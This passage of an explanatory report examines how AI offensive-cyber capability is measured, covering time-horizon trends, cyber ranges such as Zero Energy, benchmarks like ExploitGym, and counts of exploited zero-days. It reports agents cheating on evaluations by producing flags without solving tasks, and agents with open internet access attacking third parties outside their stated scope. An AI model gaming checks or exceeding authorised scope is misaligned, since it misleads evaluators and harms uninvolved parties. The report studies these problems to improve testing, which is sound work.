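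The Lyptus study grew out of an earlier estimate by Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months, with a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Peters describes the later study as an extension of METR's method in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page about the grant that paid for part of the work. The later study is therefore a better-measured version of his first estimate, not a separate confirmation by another team.

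Lyptus and AISI also measured how far downloadable models trail the leading models. Lyptus put GLM-5 about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. On 70 of its own tasks, AISI found that the later GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest models released four months before it. If downloadable models continue to follow this closely, restricting access to a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months.

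### Anthropic's six-month doubling

When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, it wrote that its evaluations had shown "cyber capabilities doubling in six months". This figure, which is not a time-horizon estimate, is probably based on Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), posted six weeks earlier. The post reports results on 37 of the 40 problems in Cybench, a set taken from hacking contests. Given ten attempts at each problem, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% in February 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that autumn.

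The success rate doubled, but it cannot double again, because that would take it above 100%. A doubled success rate also doesn't mean the model can handle tasks twice as long, because the newly solved problems might be slightly or much harder than the ones it solved before.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* turns Anthropic's statement into a steady rate of growth, describing AI capabilities as "doubling every six months", although Anthropic had compared two models on one benchmark. The six-month figure happens to be close to the time-horizon estimates, but it doesn't add to the evidence for them.

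### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Human times | How it counts success | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Over a third measured, the rest estimated | 80%, up to 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Study with ten experts | 50%, up to 2 million tokens | 5.7 months since 2024; 9.8 since 2019 | 4.3-fold; 2.3-fold |
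| AISI, November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Mostly estimated | 50%, one attempt | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |

Lyptus got doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months from the same study by changing only the year the trend starts. METR's results also depend on the start date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 129 days for software tasks after 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, compared with the 207 days METR first found for the period from 2019. A later start date reflects recent progress better but leaves fewer models to fit. Press accounts sometimes mix up the two periods. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, when it showed one every seven.

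**Choice of tasks.** In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That raised estimated yearly growth from about tenfold to about 17-fold, without any new progress by the models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and accepts that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity.

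The success threshold has a large effect on the time horizon but little effect on how fast it grows. In METR's first study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days. AISI's November estimate of the growth rate was also the same at both thresholds.

**Computing budget.** When Lyptus raised the token limit from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, and an attacker can get the same gain immediately by paying for more tokens. AISI keeps its limit fixed so that it can compare old models with new ones, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It may also understate how fast they improve, since AISI finds that recent models benefit more from extra tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress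 on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which uses larger simulated networks, results kept rising with the budget without levelling off.

**Human times.** Peters used AI to help estimate the human times for many tasks in his first study, and he based others on the fastest teams in hacking contests. He later agreed with a reader that such teams are much faster than a typical expert, which could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), he adds that all of the long tasks came from contests and that he had given the models only one attempt at each.

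For these reasons, joining points from different studies into one trend is misleading. The best models in Peters's study had a six-minute horizon in mid-2025, and the best in Lyptus's had about three hours in early 2026. Joined, these figures would imply a doubling about every seven weeks. Most of that apparent growth probably comes from better estimates of how long the tasks take people and from changes in how the researchers ran the models.

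The two 2026 estimates agree fairly well for models released since 2024, with doubling times between 4.7 and 5.7 months. Using METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the same 80% threshold and a similar period. Growth of four to six times a year is a reasonable summary for short, well-defined hacking tasks. Because all of these estimates use METR's method, a fault in it could affect them all.

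### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known, although people's times differ and some people fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizon estimates, such as three hours, were less reliable than the estimated doubling time of five months. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As Kwa and colleagues explained in 2025, an error that makes tasks look longer than they are lengthens every model's horizon by about the same proportion, so it hardly changes the slope of the trend.

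The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR timed people on changes to its own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results matched the contractors' times, so METR advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. This seriously limits the measure's use for predicting office work, but it matters less for intrusions, because an attacker usually starts out knowing little about the victim's systems. The attacker has less of an advantage against a human defender who knows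 the systems well and is watching.

### Too few long tasks

The best models can do the longest tasks in AISI's set, so the results don't show at what task length their reliability starts to fall. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

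METR has the same difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the test has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

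METR updated its chart again in November. According to Newsroom America, it added open-ended tasks and much longer tasks. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but timing people on them is expensive. A single attempt at a 100-hour task takes an expert two and a half working weeks, so researchers will probably have to rely more on estimates.

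Even within the measured range, equal multiples of time may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the AIs as 30-minute tasks. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, part of the fast growth came from progress through a range in which longer tasks are barely harder. AISI's 16-minute time horizon for Sonnet 4.5 is within that range, while those of the newest models are above it.

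### Known answers and false successes

Many hacking tasks come from public contests, and players often publish their solutions afterwards. A model trained on a published solution may recall it instead of working it out. This contamination would inflate the horizons, and it would also inflate the doubling rate if newer models were trained on more solutions than older ones.

METR partly checked for the effect of memorised answers by testing agents on its own unpublished software changes. The agents performed about as well as contractors' completion times predicted, which suggests that memorisation does not explain METR's whole trend. The sample was small and did not cover hacking. Memorisation is more likely to distort estimates that rely heavily on old contest problems than to distort METR's.

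Agents can also cheat, as OpenAI's did on ExploitGym. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours. METR replies that it searches for cheating with software and by hand, and that several people check suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon. Still, undetected cheating would distort horizon estimates most on the longest tasks, because a few results there largely determine the newest models' horizons.

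### Half the time or nearly every time

A 50% success rate is too low for much ordinary work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was more than five times as long as the 80% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because, it says, measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and small choices in the method would greatly affect the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

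For GPT-5, the small choice of which curve to use changes the estimated task length at 99% success fourfold, even though both curves put 50% success at 137 minutes. Extending the logistic curve puts 99% success at tasks of about 30 seconds. If GPT-5 instead had a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work, so that its success rate halved every 137 minutes, the estimate would be about two minutes.

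How reliable an agent must be depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. For a group like the one behind the October campaign against online shops, which could tolerate failing most of the time, even the 50% horizon understates the length of task an agent can usefully attempt. For a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry unnoticed, the relevant figure is closer to the 99% horizon, which nobody can measure yet.

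### No defenders

AISI's tasks have no defenders, and AISI says its results do not indicate how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. A failed attempt in a test only uses up tokens, but in a real network it might set off an alarm, and the defenders can then change passwords or disconnect a machine. An agent that needs 20 attempts could do well in the test but fail against a company that reacts to the third. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests.

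In 2025, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both. This gives some support to the estimated growth rate, although none of the tasks pitted an agent against a skilled person trying to stop it.

Testing agents without defenders is more realistic than it sounds, because some of the companies that Claude entered during tests had not noticed. The results of such tests may apply fairly well to organisations like these, but they probably overstate what an agent could do to a bank with a staffed security centre.

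### Projecting the trend

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They gave the latest likely date as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the estimate moved to around 2027. They called the calculation naive because it left out future changes in the trend and the difference between tests and real work, which they considered the largest uncertainties.

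METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR cannot rule out growth that later levels off, because such growth looks exponential at first, but it had seen no sign of slowing. It also warns that when a levelling curve is fitted to the early part alone, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings.

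Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions, though the two described here were too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The first two models that followed AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time also exceeded its trend.

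Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections are far too high for real work. He compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Forecasters derived the horizons he criticises from models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements, so his comparison is evidence against the extrapolation more than against the original method. Part of the gap may also come from the human times. If the companies based task lengths on employees who know the systems, the difference METR found in its contractor comparison could alone account for a factor of five to 18. That would still leave a gap of at least about twofold, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

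## Test networks, benchmarks and counts of real attacks

A time horizon summarises how well a model does on small, separate tasks, but an intruder has to link many such tasks. Researchers test this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through to reach a final target. They also run benchmarks, which are large sets of standard tasks that other laboratories can repeat, and look for the effects of AI in records of real attacks.

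### How a cyber range measures progress

AISI had two test networks in the spring of 2026. The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI divides the attack on The Last Ones into 32 steps, which would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. The attack has nine milestones, from first scouting to control of the whole network.

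Counting completed steps gives partial credit to runs that fail. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in two of ten attempts, and a chart in The Decoder shows an average of about 22 steps. If two runs completed all 32 steps, the other eight averaged between 19 and 20, more than half the total. But some steps are harder than others, and the average doesn't show whether most runs got stuck at the same point, which a defender would want to know.

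The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, 40 times the limit on its separate tasks. On its chart of steps completed against tokens used, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, so a higher limit would hardly have helped them. AISI thinks recent models would probably keep improving beyond 100 million. A new model's low score may therefore be due as much to the token limit as to the model's ability.

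| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

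The table gives AISI's later count for GPT-5.5, which was one higher than its first. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded three and six times, but with ten runs per model, that difference could be due to chance. The later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

### The hardest range so far

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest range, a network with stronger security controls, in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

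Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy also has no planted attack path. Designers of ordinary ranges leave a route to the target, so an agent can succeed by recognising a typical exercise. On Zero Energy, the models had to find weaknesses that AISI had not planted, which is closer to what an intruder does.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave it a head start. A similar real attack would probably take longer and cost more, but the comparison between the three models still holds if they all had the same head start. With only 12 runs, all successful, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%.

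*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

Active defenders could change such results considerably. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on static networks, depending on the scenario, and 0 to 55% of the time once the researchers added defending agents. In one scenario, a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a leading model took about two hours. The defenders were AI agents, so the study does not show how a human security team would have done.

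### What benchmarks test

In Cybench, the set of contest problems that Anthropic used in 2025, the agent proves it has solved a problem by submitting the flag. ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on flaws in ordinary programs, in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and in the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack and obtain a flag. In the related benchmark CyberGym, the agent only has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

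The best ExploitGym scores that Siddik lists are 157 tasks solved (17%) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5. These percentages understate the models' ability, because 30 to 40% of the targets probably cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. If those targets are excluded, Mythos Preview solved between 25 and 29%.

The scores are probably also out of date. In OpenAI's tests, there were only 198 tasks that no model had solved, so at least one model had solved each of the other 700. Combining many attempts by several models gives a higher total than one model's score, and some of the solutions may have involved cheating, but 700 is still far more than 157.

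A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its problems, so their scores no longer show which model is better. Cybench was already close to saturation in autumn 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about three-quarters of its problems. AISI's set of 95 separate tasks is in a similar position. Digital Watch reports that average pass rates on the expert-level tasks in spring 2026 were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

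FrontierCyber, a benchmark by the testing company Irregular, still left models room to improve in mid-2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates, but every solved challenge is a break-in to a current, commonly used system under test conditions. The most serious flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found were ones GPT-5.5 had also found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. Using current software makes the test realistic but complicates comparisons over time, because the software's makers will repair the flaws.

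Scores from different benchmarks can't be combined into one trend because, as Siddik points out, the benchmarks differ in their tasks, harnesses and definitions of success. Irregular, for example, reports the result from whichever harness worked best, whereas AISI uses one simple harness for its separate tasks. Both choices are reasonable, but Irregular's will tend to produce higher scores.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

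Most benchmarks test only attack. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI was better at attack or defence by running 23 matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. One agent on each team defended the team's machine while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

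| Result | Teams, out of 46 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got in | 13 (28%) | 17–43% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 (54%) | 40–68% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 (24%) | 14–38% |
| Did both, and no attacker got in | 7 (15%) | 8–28% |

The defenders did better than the attackers only when a single repair counted as success. Many repairs broke a service that the team had to keep running, and once that counted against the defenders, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study's sample is too small to establish the near-parity it reports. The true difference between the attackers' 28% and the defenders' 24% could be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it treats the two teams in a match as independent although both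 faced the same kind of machine.

The rules also affected the result. Defenders had full administrator access to their machines, while attackers received only an address. Fifteen minutes is short for an attack with several stages, and only three matches were won by capturing a flag. People had to redirect some of the agents, so the experiment did not test full autonomy. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the study. The experiment shows how much the result depends on the definition of a successful defence, but it is less useful for settling whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

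### How unsanctioned attacks changed testing

A correct flag shows that an agent has the right answer but not that it broke into anything, since OpenAI's agents could generate ExploitGym's flags without solving the tasks. METR (2026) measured how much cheating can affect results when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. Counting attempts to cheat as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure keeps it from inflating a score but may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

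Some newer tests therefore examine how an agent reached its goal. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces open test networks with software that records each run and checks the evidence that an attack took place. Anyone can repeat an open test, but its contents may end up in the training data of later models.

It is harder to decide how much internet access to give an agent during a test. A test without a connection may underestimate what the agent could do, but agents with open access have attacked third parties in several tests. Clear instructions are not enough to prevent this. OpenAI notes that the prompt in AISI's July test identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

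AISI's staff must now justify internet access for each test. AISI already controlled agents' connections closely in its other evaluations, so the cyber ranges had been an exception. In August it also said it would check that tasks could be solved in the intended way, and that it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Siddik recommends that testers list every tool, credential and network route available to the agent, try those routes before the run, and decide who can stop it. Trying the routes beforehand would probably have revealed the open connections in the tests linked to Irregular.

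The new precautions make old and new scores harder to compare. A model may do worse because it can no longer download a tool, or because a monitor ended its run. Testers could rerun older models under the new rules to separate these effects from changes in ability, but long runs are expensive.

### Counts of exploited flaws

Tests can't show how much attackers use these abilities, so researchers turn to field indicators, which are statistics on real attacks. One of the best known is Google's count of exploited zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 (about eight per month) in 2025. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year.

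The size of the jump depends partly on whether the monthly average of 11 includes August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the same figure from a Google study of data up to August. If it includes August's 22, the previous seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025. Google may also have revised the August count upwards after the study. Charrier and colleagues warn that such counts are incomplete and change as investigators learn more.

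August was still unusual. If zero-days appeared independently at 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur less than once in 400 months. But they do not appear independently. Attackers often combine several flaws, and one investigation can uncover them all, so a single month is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Google also counts attacks on flaws that vendors have already disclosed and fixed. With these included, attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). Google attributed the increase to faster attacks on known, serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". If these totals include the same zero-days as Google's separate count, exploited zero-days rose by about half, from 7.5 to 11 a month, while other exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about three to between six and seven a month. The two groups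 therefore contributed about equally to the monthly increase.

The growth is consistent with attackers using AI to study software updates, as exploit_agent did. Google calls this only a possibility, and there are other explanations. Chinese espionage groups had already become better at sharing attack code, which Google says greatly shortened the time between disclosure and widespread attacks. Defenders are also publishing far more flaws, which gives attackers more to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, though attackers exploited only about one in 431.

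AI can raise the count even if no attacker uses it. In February, a research agent working for defenders found a serious flaw in a remote-access product. Six groups of attackers exploited it within a week of its disclosure, the first within four days. An exploited flaw that AI discovered may therefore have been found by defenders rather than attackers.

The public catalogue of flaws has no standard label for those that AI found, and cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without listing them, so analysts have to judge from other evidence. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack code that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It had "high confidence" that AI was involved because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. As with other AI-written scripts, these signs are better evidence that AI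 wrote the code than that it found the flaw.

### Time to exploitation

Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch for a software flaw and the first known attack on that flaw. The security vendor Zafran, citing Mandiant's 2026 report, writes that this average fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, which means that the first known attacks came, on average, before the patch.

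Most of that fall cannot be due to AI agents, because it began years before any agent could carry out an attack. The average also depends on how many flaws attackers exploit before an update is available, and how early. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the update and one flaw 100 days before. The average is minus one day, although defenders had ten days to install the update for nine of the ten flaws. A few more long-running zero-days could therefore lower the average even if attackers were no faster at turning updates into attacks.

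Detection also distorts the figure, because investigators can date only the earliest attack they have found. Better records can reveal an earlier one and shorten the measured time. For tracking agents, a more useful measure would be the time between an update's release and the first attack, counting only known flaws, but it would still require evidence of how the attackers worked.

### Incident databases

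Incident databases collect reports of AI systems causing harm. They preserve details that a statistic leaves out, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how many attacks happen. Many entries come from press reports or company disclosures, including the one on David Kennedy's 14-minute attack.

New reporting duties, press interest and searches of old records can all increase the number of entries in a database. A database that dated incidents by publication would show a sudden rise in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed three test incidents, although the earliest of them happened in April. Attacks that companies never notice would not appear. Entries also vary in scale, from the harassment of a single maintainer to a campaign against more than 100 companies.

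### Measuring uplift

Neither the counts nor the databases measure uplift, the advantage AI gives an attacker. Zhang describes three ways developers assess misuse: automated tests, expert attempts to misuse a model, and trials with people. Trials with people can measure uplift most directly, by giving similar groups the same task, one with AI and one without. But the result depends on who takes part and what the comparison group may use. AI may greatly help a beginner with no tools but do little for an expert who already has good free software.

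Anthropic describes uplift in real attacks in terms of speed, scale and depth, where depth is roughly how much an attacker can do with each victim. Among the cases from 2026, the ShinyHunters token theft was fast, the October campaign against online shops had many victims, and the espionage group GTG-20006 studied a stolen drone system in detail.

None of the cases shows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Stolen credentials, free hacking tools and badly protected victims could explain part of the result. Anthropic attempted a comparison by estimating that one operator did the work of about ten, but the people who made the estimate had seen only the AI-assisted campaign.

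### Which questions the measures can answer

| Measure | Timeliness | Realism | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ranges | Can be ready soon after a model's release if testers have access | A whole intrusion, but usually no defenders | Good on one range with a fixed budget, until models solve it every time |
| Benchmarks | The quickest to repeat with a new model | Usually one part of an attack | Good until saturation, if cheating and published answers are kept out |
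| Field indicators | Often weeks or months late, with later revisions | Real attackers and victims | Poor, because detection and reporting also change |

Cyber ranges are best for finding out whether a model can link the stages of an intrusion without help. Zero Energy tested this with two models on one network without active defenders. Benchmarks are better for comparing models on a particular skill, because they contain many more tasks and a run costs less. A high score in either is evidence of ability, but a low score is only weak evidence of inability, since a larger budget or a better harness might raise it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's House of Commons, more broadly, that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

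Field indicators can show whether attackers are exploiting more flaws or acting faster, even if nobody thought to test for such a change. Only evidence from the individual attacks can establish how much of the change is due to agents. A company can still use field indicators to decide how quickly to install updates, because the deadline is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the attack.
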